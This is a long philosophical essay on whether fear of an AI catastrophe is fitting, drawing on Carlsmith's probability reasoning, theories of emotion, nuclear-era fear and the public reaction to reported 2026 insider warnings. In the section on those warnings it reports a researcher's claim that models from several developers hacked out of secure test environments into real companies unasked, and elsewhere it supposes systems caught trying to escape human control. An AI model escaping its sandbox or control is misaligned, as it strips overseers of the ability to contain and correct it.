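Carlsmith's numbers suggested that he had made a mistake. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65 percent. Since the catastrophe required such AI, the chance of catastrophe if people built it was 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8 percent. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to put the danger much higher than 8 percent.

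This is a problem because a rational person's present credence equals the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she expected her later credence to be higher on average, and trusted it, she would already have reason to raise her present one.

She can still predict which way her credence will move. Suppose she is about to read an election result and is 99 percent sure that a particular candidate has won. There is a 99 percent chance that her credence will rise to 1 and a 1 percent chance that it will fall to 0. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, which is her present credence.

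The principle also limits how likely a large rise can be. Let p be her present credence in a catastrophe, and let q be the chance that it will rise to at least k times p. If it doesn't rise that far, it can't be lower than 0. The average of her later credences is therefore at least q × kp. Since this average equals p,

q × kp ≤ p, and so q ≤ 1/k.

Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent. She should therefore think there is at most a 50 percent chance that her estimate will ever reach 2 percent, at most a 10 percent chance that it will ever reach 10 percent, and at most a 2 percent chance that it will ever reach 50 percent. These limits hold even though her estimate might fall again afterwards. Suppose she thought it had a 30 percent chance of reaching 10 percent at some point. If she trusts her future judgment, catastrophe is at least 10 percent likely in those cases, so they alone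 would make it at least 3 percent likely overall, which is inconsistent with her estimate of 1 percent.

This is awkward for skeptics who say that a certain kind of evidence would make them worry. Carlsmith gives the example of someone waiting for a paper in *Nature*. If such a paper would raise her credence to 10 percent, and she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that one will appear, her credence should already be at least 3 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that credence should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever reach 0.2 percent.

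The limit applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure of doom gives survival a 0.01 percent chance, and should see at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that no matching limit applies to how likely a credence is to fall. A person whose credence is 10 percent can have a 60 percent chance of dropping to 5 percent, provided she also has a 40 percent chance of rising to 17.5 percent.

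### When worry can predictably rise

Carlsmith thinks people who consider a catastrophe unlikely will usually grow calmer as evidence comes in, but he describes an exception that Grace suggested to him. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you. Your estimate of your chance of dying is now 8 percent, but you are 80 percent confident that you will see no sign and raise that estimate to 10 percent. The rise is exactly as likely as the limit allows, since 10 percent is 1.25 times 8 percent, and 1/1.25 is 0.8.

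Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive and likely to be safe is in a similar position. She can expect to worry more as AI improves, and less once it has proved harmless. This pattern holds only if the evidence about safety comes late. If you could hear from far upstream that the waterfall was small, you would feel safer before you reached it.

The exception explains only a small rise. On his 2021 figures, Carlsmith could expect his estimate of the risk to rise from 5 percent to about 8 percent if advanced AI arrived, but not to 50 percent unless he also learned something surprising.

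He doesn't think people should hold their estimates down to look consistent. He more than doubled his own soon after the report, and says it is best to say "oops" in such cases. He also admits that his concern varies from day to day. Grace suggested that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimates could change without their having learned anything. People's estimates are rough enough that breaking the rule is a reason to think again, but it doesn't show which estimate was wrong.

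### Whether the limit applies to fear

If fitting fear were proportional to credence, it would have to obey the same rule, but on other views it would not. For example, if fear is fitting only above a credence of 5 percent, Ana should feel none today, but she may have as much as a 20 percent chance of reaching that threshold later. Her calm can therefore be fitting now even if she expects, on average, to be more afraid in the future.

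The square-root rule gives the opposite result. Suppose Ana will eventually find out for certain whether the catastrophe is coming. If she learns that it is, then under the rule she should be ten times as afraid as she should be now, ignoring the possibility that dread would replace her fear. But she has only a 1 percent chance of learning this, so her average future fear is a tenth of what she should feel now.

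A weaker principle is still plausible. If a person's evidence about a danger stays the same, the range of fear that fits it should too. Carlsmith felt little fear before he tried the new models and more afterwards, although the models were roughly what he had expected. Unless the range was wide enough to include both reactions, one of them didn't fit his evidence. We can't tell from the principle whether he had been too calm before or became too worried afterwards.

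### Feelings that conflict with beliefs

Philosophers call an emotion *recalcitrant* if it conflicts with a person's judgment and she can't reason it away. The usual example is an airline passenger who is afraid even though she believes flying is safe. Carlsmith had the reverse problem of believing in a danger but feeling little fear.

*Preparing for the worst* (Armitage 2025) reviews a dispute about what is irrational in the passenger's fear. Michael Brady thinks the fear itself is irrational, because it wastes her attention and inclines her towards a belief she has already rejected. By similar reasoning, Carlsmith's calm would be irrational if it drew his attention away from a danger he believed in. Sabine Döring thinks the passenger is irrational only if she lets the fear influence her actions or reasoning, for example by taking a slower and more expensive train. On Döring's view, Carlsmith's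 calm may not have been irrational, since he went on to research the danger for a living.

Even if Döring is right, the passenger's fear doesn't fit, because the plane is safe. Similarly, Carlsmith's calm could have been rational and still too weak a response to the danger.

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) offers an explanation of how feelings can conflict with beliefs. Visitors to the Grand Canyon can walk out on a glass platform thousands of feet above the canyon floor. They believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some cling to the side. Gendler says these visitors *alieve* that they are in danger. An alief is a cluster of linked thoughts, feelings and impulses triggered by something in a person's surroundings or mind, regardless of what the person believes. In one experiment, people were reluctant to eat sugar from a bottle labeled as cyanide, even though they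 had watched someone fill it with sugar and had attached the label themselves.

On this account, Carlsmith believed that AI was dangerous but alieved that everything was normal, because the cars and grass outside his window set off only ordinary associations. Conversations with the new models set off different ones. Gendler also discusses Hume's story about the Athenians, who voted against a secret plan after hearing only that it was very advantageous and very unjust. Hume thought they would have been more tempted if they had known that the plan was to burn the other Greeks' ships. The word "catastrophe" may likewise leave people unmoved because it gives no details.

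Some philosophers doubt that we need a new kind of mental state to explain such cases. Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of them. Schwitzgebel (2010) holds in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that people who sincerely assert something but are disposed to act as if it were false are somewhere between believing it and not believing it. Rowbottom defends in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* the view that people's credences can change with their circumstances, so a man who says death isn't bad may become less sure of this when he is about to die.

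If Carlsmith's credence on an ordinary day was really close to zero, his calm matched it and any mistake was in what he believed, but if his credence was 5 percent all along, any mistake was in what he felt. His account suggests some of each, since he felt little and also gave an estimate that he soon thought too low.

### Vividness and fit

How vivid a danger seems depends on the person thinking about it, as Grace's remark about 1935 implies, and the same danger isn't greater for someone with a better imagination. The drop below the glass platform is extremely vivid, but the visitors are safe. The gruesome description of cancer that some of Sunstein's students read didn't make their risk any larger. It is therefore a weak defense of Carlsmith's calm to say that fear is supposed to respond to dangers we can picture, so that nobody is required to fear an abstraction.

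Vividness may still help a person understand how bad something would be. Someone who has only read that "everyone would die" may not have taken in what it means, which would explain why she isn't afraid but wouldn't show that fear is out of place. Not everyone needs a vivid picture, though. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay had assumed since childhood that humanity would probably die out before it settled the galaxy, and could feel that AI might be the cause without imagining how.

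If fear responds to what is unsafe, as de Vignemont holds, then calm may be justified when someone has a danger under control. An expert snake handler could be calm for this reason, but Carlsmith didn't think anyone knew how to control the systems he was worried about. So if the danger was as great as he believed, and if Fritz is right that a lack of fear can be unfitting, his calm was probably a mistake.

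### Trying to feel what one believes

There are ways Carlsmith could have tried to frighten himself, but it doesn't follow that he should have. He points out that people have rituals for taking in the fact that they will die, such as putting ashes on their foreheads, and Gendler agrees with Aristotle that we have to train our habits to match our considered beliefs. Someone who feels the danger now may also avoid later regret over what she said or failed to do while calm. But Carlsmith warns that making a catastrophe vivid isn't always good for people.

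*A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can), describes what can go wrong when someone comes to feel the danger. About six months before writing it, Nathan, as Carlsmith calls the writer, had come to feel both the certainty of death and the risk from AI. Nathan reports becoming depressed, having less motivation to work, caring less about others relative to self-preservation, postponing exams and running a student group badly. Nathan also reports benefits, including examining the arguments about AI more closely.

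Nathan gives several reasons why other people might fare better, including Nathan's own history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time. The two realizations also coincided, so it is hard to know how much of the harm came from thinking about AI. Most of these harms may be good reasons not to cultivate fear, but they are the wrong kind of reason to conclude that fear is unfitting.

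Nathan's opinions about AI safety improved slightly, but Nathan thinks one cost of feeling these beliefs was that it became harder, overall, to form true ones. If fear often has this effect, a person who makes herself feel a warranted fear may become worse at judging whether it is still warranted.

The benefits also depend on whether a person needs fear to act. Nathan had always been good at acting on beliefs without feeling them. A third commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalled seeing how quickly COVID was spreading in Italy in early 2020 and writing to a university to ask it to move classes online. The danger felt real to the commenter only after the university did so. People who can act without fear have little to gain from frightening themselves. The case for trying to feel fear is stronger for someone who says the risk is serious but does nothing about it.

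### What has happened since 2023

When Carlsmith wrote his essay, GPT-4 was new and GPT-5 was hypothetical. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In one of his examples, a person in 2023 is 80 percent confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She guesses that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, so her overall credence is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18.

But if encountering such a model would in fact raise her credence to 50 percent, and she trusts that reaction, she should have said 42 percent in 2023. Anyone who made a similar forecast about GPT-5 can now compare it with how worried they became.

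Carlsmith has become more pessimistic. In November 2025 he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI. He put the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future in the double digits. That is at least twice his 2021 estimate, although the earlier figure covered only the years to 2070. Vividness can't fully explain the change, because he says that working out a detailed plan for making superintelligent AI safe made him more pessimistic.

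He still easily loses emotional contact with what is at stake. He recalls a dinner with colleagues who made global health grants, and how seriously they took decisions about which children would live or die. The dinner reminded him that his own work had stakes too. He writes that part of him was excited about the new job, but another part felt "heavier" because he didn't think humanity was ready for what the work involved.

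At Anthropic, he has continued to argue, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that humanity should be able to slow AI down if safety requires it. He suggests that people who find the danger silly ask themselves what evidence would change their minds, and what they would want done if it did. Anyone who can name such evidence can then ask how likely it is to appear.

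## Nuclear war and fear that lasts for decades

Carlsmith's fear grew as AI became easier to picture, but most people's fear of nuclear weapons has faded. According to Liberties' *Against Nuclear Stoicism, or the Wisdom of Fear*, the world has known for eighty years that a few countries could destroy civilization in an instant, and has got used to this much as people get used to the chance of being hit by a car or bitten by a shark. Since the weapons are still there, perhaps people have stopped feeling a fear that still fits, or perhaps it can be fitting for fear to fade while the danger remains. Many people would say instead that the fear was always a mistake because the war never came.

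### How nuclear worry rose and fell

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Sibylle Escalona and her colleagues asked 311 children and teenagers how the world might be different when they grew up. The question didn't mention war, but about 70 percent brought up nuclear weapons or a destructive war. Later surveys included direct questions about worry. Jerald Bachman, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reported in 1983 that the share of American high school seniors who often worried about nuclear war had risen from about 7 percent in 1976 to about 31 percent in 1982. His figures came from a national survey of roughly 17,000 seniors a year, though not every student got every question.

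The two studies are hard to compare, since a child can mention a war without being afraid of it. But in Bachman's figures alone, frequent worry more than quadrupled in six years, while the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew much more slowly. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union got worse over the same period, so war may have become more likely, and more fear may have been fitting. The surveys don't establish whether too few students were worried in 1976 or too many in 1982.

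### Why people might fear too little

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, an essay from the late 1950s, the philosopher Günther Anders argued that people were living in an age of "inability to fear", and rejected the common idea that it was an age of fear.

Anders's main explanation was that people can now make things whose effects they can't imagine or feel. At best, he thought, we can repent of killing one man and perhaps picture the deaths of ten, but we can destroy a hundred thousand people without difficulty. He called this mismatch the Promethean gap. He thought it was dangerous because imagination and feeling normally hold people back, but they restrain the largest acts least. In *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Fuchs applies the concept to today's digital economy.

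Anders also blamed the division of labor. Citizens assume that nuclear weapons are the business of politicians and generals, so they think they aren't allowed to interfere and soon conclude that they don't need to worry either. Sometimes it makes sense to leave a danger to others, as when competent firefighters have a fire under control. But Anders denied that anyone was competent to deal with the possible end of the world, and leaving a danger to people who can't control it doesn't reduce it.

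Anders's remedy was to "have the courage to be afraid", and to force yourself to feel as much fear as the danger deserves. Yet in *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, written after the 1986 reactor accident, he admitted that nobody seems able to stay constantly aware of an invisible danger. These views are consistent if, as Fritz believes, the standard of fit can require more than people can manage. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) recounts that Anders also told his readers to frighten their neighbors. The fact that the fear would fit doesn't settle whether to do that, which is partly a moral and political question.

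Anders thought this fear should last forever. Even if governments destroyed every bomb, people would still know how to build more, so "the terror remains and so should your fear". He was right that the danger would never fall to zero. But a world without bombs, where someone would have to rebuild them first, is much safer than one with thousands of missiles ready to launch, and a person equally afraid in both would be ignoring the difference. Similarly, if governments closed the most advanced AI projects, the knowledge would survive and some fear might still be fitting, but less than before.

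### Numbness and reasonable calm

The psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and found that many had stopped feeling almost at once. One man, whose job was to cremate the dead, had handled bodies as if they were freight. Years later, he was horrified by how businesslike he had been. Lifton called this loss of feeling "psychic numbing" and later used the idea to explain how people who had never been near an explosion could live with nuclear weapons.

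Numbness may have helped the survivors keep going, but that is the wrong kind of reason to call it fitting, and it didn't make what they saw any less terrible. It is harder to tell when a calm person is numb. If we count everyone who is calm about nuclear war as numb, we rule out reasonable calm altogether and use Lifton's idea to dismiss people instead of answering them.

Some signs can help identify numbness. The man's later horror suggests that he came to think his earlier feelings didn't fit what he had been doing. A numb person may avoid reminders of the danger or be unable to say why she isn't afraid. Someone who can explain why she thinks war is unlikely, and who stays calm when she thinks hard about it, is probably not numb, though she may be wrong.

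### Whether fear can fittingly run its course

In *The Rationality of Emotional Change*, Oded Na'aman argues that an emotion can fittingly weaken even when its object has not changed. Grief is his main example. A year after a friend's death, the loss is the same, but most people would think it fitting to grieve less. Some philosophers disagree. Dan Moller, for instance, thinks grief remains fitting for as long as we love the person who died, so we need some other excuse for recovering.

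Na'aman thinks such philosophers wrongly assume that if a fact makes an emotion fitting once, it must keep making it fitting for as long as it remains a fact. He adds *length* to D'Arms and Jacobson's shape and size. If you spill some milk, regret may fit for a moment but not all day. He calls an emotion *rationally self-consuming* if it becomes less fitting the longer it lasts.

Na'aman treats a year of grieving as a *background condition*, which affects whether a fact is a reason without being a reason itself, so the year is not a reason to stop grieving. Love works similarly. If Na'aman loves Helen and she dies, he grieves over her death and not over his love, but his love explains why her death gives him a reason to grieve.

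On his view, whether grief may fittingly fade depends on whether you have already grieved, not on time alone. If you learn of a friend's death years late, your grief may fittingly fade later than if you had heard at once. Na'aman (2020), in *Emotions and Process Rationality*, compares this to applause, which dies down even though the audience hasn't changed its mind about the performance.

Whether fear works like this is less clear. Na'aman suggests that intense fear may fittingly give way to, for example, an intention to deal with the threat. But he admits that the opposing view looks plausible. If a bear is staring at you, it hardly seems to matter whether you were already afraid of it a minute ago. Grief and applause respond to something that is over, while the harm you fear from the bear may still come.

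Suppose a woman has lived beside a volcano for forty years. She was very frightened at first, then made an escape plan, and now seldom thinks about it. She doesn't seem to be making a mistake, perhaps partly because her plan has reduced the danger to her. If she would be just as calm without a plan, it is harder to say that her calm is fitting.

The process view also excuses less of people's calm about nuclear war than one might expect. Most of the high school seniors Bachman surveyed in 1976 were about four years old during the Cuban missile crisis. Few of them can have spent years being afraid, so their fear probably hadn't run its course. Their parents' fear doesn't count as theirs, just as a mother's grief for her brother doesn't mean that her son has grieved.

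Fritz doubts that anxiety generally becomes less fitting the longer you feel it. Suppose you learn at 8 a.m. that someone you love will have a dangerous operation, and you won't hear the result until a minute after midnight. If anxiety fittingly faded with time, you should be less anxious at midnight than at noon. Fritz thinks it would be fitting to be more anxious at midnight, when you are about to find out, although the odds haven't changed. He grants that this doesn't refute the process view. Na'aman himself thinks some attitudes, such as love, fittingly deepen the longer they last, and anxiety could fittingly build up over a long wait. But the example does count against assuming that anxiety always fittingly fades.

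With nuclear war, however, nobody knows when the waiting will end, or whether it will, so we can learn little from the operation about a fear that has lasted sixty years.

*The Rationality of Emotions Across Time* argues, more skeptically, that the way our emotions change over time often makes no sense. On this view, we suffer from a kind of blindness, though we can still appeal to practical reasons for feeling more or less. If this is right, people who have grown used to nuclear weapons no longer see a danger that still merits fear, and they may be better off not seeing it.

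Some fading is easy to explain, because a person's own risk falls as she ages. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of nuclear war every year. A woman of 20 who will otherwise live to 80 has about a 45 percent chance of seeing one. At 70, her chance is about 10 percent. If she fears only for herself, she should be less afraid at 70, although the world is no safer, but her age makes no difference to how much she should fear for her grandchildren.

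### Someone who has feared AI for years

Suppose Miriam began to fear an AI catastrophe in 2014, and her friend Paul first read about it last week. They now have the same evidence and give the same odds of catastrophe. On the process view, it could be fitting for Miriam to be much calmer than Paul, because she has already been afraid for years. This conflicts with the principle that the same evidence should support the same range of fear, unless the range is wide enough to include both Miriam's level of fear and Paul's.

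On the process view, calm isn't always fitting. Carlsmith felt little fear when he first took the danger seriously, so he couldn't have said that his fear had run its course. If Na'aman is right, Miriam's calm may be fitting because she has been through the fear and perhaps acted on it by making a plan or taking a job.

But Miriam's evidence has changed since 2014, because AI systems have become far more capable. If she now thinks a catastrophe is more likely than she did then, she has reason to fear the added risk, even though she has already feared the lower one. In the same way, a man who has finished grieving for his father still has reason to grieve when his mother dies.

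The danger from AI may also have something like a deadline. If Miriam thinks the next five years will settle whether people keep control of AI, she is a little like someone waiting for the hospital to call, and it may be fitting for her anxiety to rise even if she still puts the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent. If she expects the danger to go on indefinitely, as the nuclear danger has, she doesn't have that reason to become more anxious. On the skeptical view, any calm that comes from habit alone is a failure to see the danger, though Miriam might reasonably be glad of it.

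### Whether survival shows that the fear was unfitting

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the two countries seemed close to war. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him "between one out of three and even". The two countries didn't go to war, but that doesn't show that the people who were terrified had been wrong.

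Two of Na'aman's examples show why this doesn't follow. He imagines walking down a dark alley and freezing at the shadow of a large animal. In one version, the lights of a passing car show that a mouse cast the shadow, so there was never any danger. In the other, there is a bear, but it wanders off without noticing him. His fear of the bear was fitting, because the danger was real until the bear left. He is unharmed in both versions, so we can't infer from that whether his fear was fitting.

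Survival is some evidence, but not much. Suppose you think it equally likely that the chance of war in 1962 was 1 in 3 and that it was 1 in 100. If it was 1 in 3, peace had a probability of about 67 percent, and if it was 1 in 100, peace had a probability of 99 percent. Learning that there was no war should therefore lower your confidence in the higher figure only from 50 percent to

0.667 / (0.667 + 0.99) ≈ 0.40,

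or 40 percent. In the collider debate, survival was weaker evidence still, because nobody would have been left to observe the alternative. A nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left many people alive to say that the fearful had been right.

Eighty years without a nuclear war between great powers are stronger evidence about the risk than two weeks are. If you began by thinking that the yearly risk was equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent, eighty peaceful years should lower your confidence in the higher figure from 50 to about 33 percent. If the higher figure was 5 percent, your confidence in it should fall below 2 percent. So hindsight counts against the most extreme forecasts. In 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that, if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He was wrong to be certain, but nuclear war could be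 dangerous without being certain, so a strong fear of it could still have been fitting in 1960.

Whether fear was fitting in 1962 depends on how easily the crisis could have ended in war. Historians can look at what the leaders intended, who had the power to fire a weapon, and how many accidents nearly happened. Some of their findings suggest that the danger was greater than Americans knew. The Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion. According to later accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Other evidence suggests that the danger was smaller, since both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were looking for a way to avoid war and made concessions to do so.

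If it turned out that there had been almost no chance of war, the public's fear would have been warranted but unfitting, like fear of the mouse's shadow. It would have been warranted because people could see the missiles in the newspapers and couldn't know what Khrushchev intended.

Similarly, if no AI catastrophe has happened by 2060, that alone will not show whether today's fear was a response to real danger. Researchers may have learned by then that powerful systems were easy to make safe all along, in which case the fear was like fear of the mouse, which was harmless. But if companies caught several systems trying to escape human control and stopped them only just in time, the danger was real, as it was with the bear.

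### Jonas and the worst forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it would be "the height of injustice" to mock prophets of doom when the doom doesn't arrive, because they make their prophecies to prevent it (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). If an engineer reports a crack in a dam and workers repair it, nobody should mock her because the dam held. But we can examine the crack, and without evidence of that kind, an alarmist could take credit for every quiet year. Even if a warning did prevent a disaster, this wouldn't show that the fear behind it was proportionate.

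Jonas also thought that fear could teach people something. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he proposed a "heuristics of fear" (a heuristic is a method of discovery). Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, explains that, for Jonas, we know what we don't want much sooner than what we want, so moral philosophers should consult our fears before our wishes. Since the worst effects of technology may be far in the future, Jonas wanted people to imagine what might happen to later generations and let the thought affect them. A woman who imagines a world without people might discover that she cares about more than her own family, though she wouldn't learn how likely such a world is.

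Jonas went further and gave bad forecasts priority over good ones, because he thought nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. The obvious objection is that this rule favors the worst forecast even when there is little evidence for it. If someone thinks a gloomy forecast has a 5 percent chance of being right but is as frightened as if it were certain, their fear is too strong.

Both sides of a debate may also have frightening forecasts. During the Cold War, some people feared that keeping nuclear weapons would lead to annihilation, and others feared that giving them up would lead to conquest. Today, someone who fears that AI will destroy humanity may be arguing with someone who fears that, if democracies stop building it, a dictatorship will use it to rule the world permanently. Jonas could reply that extinction is worse than conquest. But if conquest were much more likely than extinction,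 it wouldn't be obvious who should be more afraid, and a rule based only on how bad the outcomes are couldn't settle it.

Jonas's rule is easier to defend if it is about what to do and where to start looking, not how afraid to be in the end. He called the heuristics of fear a useful "first word", but not the last. Franzini Tibaldeo notes that Jonas also thought that action requires hope and that fear should never paralyze people. Fear that someone calls up to investigate a danger doesn't have to fit at the start. A person could deliberately imagine an AI catastrophe, become frightened enough to study the evidence, and rightly end up less afraid than when she began.

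## The September 2026 warnings and fear under expert disagreement

Jonas hoped fear would lead people to study the evidence. Studying the evidence on AI may not settle much, because people who have done so for years still disagree. Many people faced this problem in September 2026, when one researcher's warning about human extinction drew over 100 million views in a few days.

### A resignation and the replies to it

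On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over, and that many of them sound calmer in the press than in private.

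Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports how two of Coxon's colleagues responded that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. In a thread archived by The Code, Marks gave reasons for worry. He wrote that developers can't program an AI to behave as they would like, and that their training methods nudge it toward better behavior without guaranteeing it. He also wrote that models from several developers had recently hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to.

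One rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI companies. He grants that Coxon can testify to what people at those companies think, but sees less reason to believe that they understand how the world works outside their technical field. He argues that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need some way to kill every last person, and says he has never seen anyone in Coxon's camp explain this with any sophistication. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) is harsher in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

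Marcus also complains that a decade of talk about doom has made the AI companies richer, and Ball calls such talk a distraction. Both complaints may be fair, but neither is relevant to whether fear of AI is fitting.

Other critics suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, which someone trying to create a scandal would be unlikely to volunteer. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he later told the BBC that colleagues were making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. It is hard to doubt that he and at least some of the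 others meant what they said.

### What a warning is evidence of

Axios said it would be reckless to ignore researchers who see models before the public does, but also called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The warnings are therefore good evidence of what some insiders believe, but sincere people can be wrong, so a listener still has to decide how much those beliefs tell her about the danger.

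How much the warnings should raise someone's credence in an AI catastrophe depends partly on how independent they are. Suppose Leila starts at 1 percent, and thinks an insider is three times as likely to issue such a warning if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. One warning should raise her credence to about 3 percent. Three independent warnings would multiply the odds by 27 and raise her credence to about 21 percent. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked for the same company and had probably read many of the same papers. If they all had exactly the same reasons, the second and third warnings shouldn't change her credence at all. It should probably end up somewhere between 3 and 21 percent.

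People who already fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, points out that Hubinger used to work at MIRI, Yudkowsky's organization. This is a fair reason to give the warning less weight. But the skeptics' views deserve less weight too, because skeptics also read and repeat one another. Hamiel, for example, refers readers to Marcus.

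Leila can learn even less from the number of people who passed the warning on. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with earlier ones. Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centers and partly to what Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more and more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Someone who had already read Leike and Sharma, and became much more frightened in September only because everyone was talking about Coxon, was not responding to new evidence about AI.

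### What the polls measure

Many Americans were worried before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles reports that in October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 adults told the polling company YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In a poll for Politico a week after the resignation, 17 percent of 2,064 adults thought it almost certain that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk, and 26 percent a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival.

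The pollsters asked different questions, so 53, 63 and 73 percent shouldn't be read as a steady rise. A person who thinks humanity has a 2 percent chance of being destroyed might call that a moderate risk, and would certainly be justified in calling herself concerned, but she shouldn't call it likely.

These answers also don't show how afraid people are. Carlsmith believed in the danger for years while feeling little, and a person can tick "very concerned" without feeling much either. SmarterArticles finds the lack of public action telling. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026 that its organizers called the largest AI safety protest so far. But frightened people may stay at home because they think marching is useless. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is a milder response than the survival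 figures might suggest.

People's concern about AI seems to depend on something besides the evidence. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill members of both parties, so some people in at least one party probably took their level of concern from their political side.

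### How far informed people differ

A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute measured the disagreement among informed people before the recent advances in AI. About half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments for months, and could win money for persuading one another. At the end, the median superforecaster still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

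The institute then had a smaller group, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, spend about two months reading and talking in an "adversarial collaboration." The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 1,321 researchers in the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, answered a question about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures. Well-known people in the industry have also given high figures, some of which Axios collected in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

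| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Extinction from AI | 10–20% |
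| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

These people disagree less than they appear to, because they were not all estimating the same thing. Someone could consistently give a 25 percent chance that things go really badly and a 2 percent chance of extinction within ten years. But the superforecasters and the AI experts answered the same question, and their medians still differed by a factor of eight.

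Estimates vary even more widely outside formal surveys. *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a credence of a few percent and reports that the philosopher David Manley's was about 30 percent. A reader replied with a guess of one in ten million for human extinction from any cause over the next ten years, based on how long a typical mammal species lasts. That basis is questionable because no earlier mammal built anything like AI.

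### Why arguments moved so few of them

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts or values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

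Podcast guests may not be typical, but the institute's second study supports the same conclusion. The two groups gave fairly close estimates for the next thousand years, with medians of about 30 and 40 percent for extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI. They disagreed much more about this century. Neither side can prove to the other how the century will turn out, and by the time they know, it may be too late for the answer to be useful.

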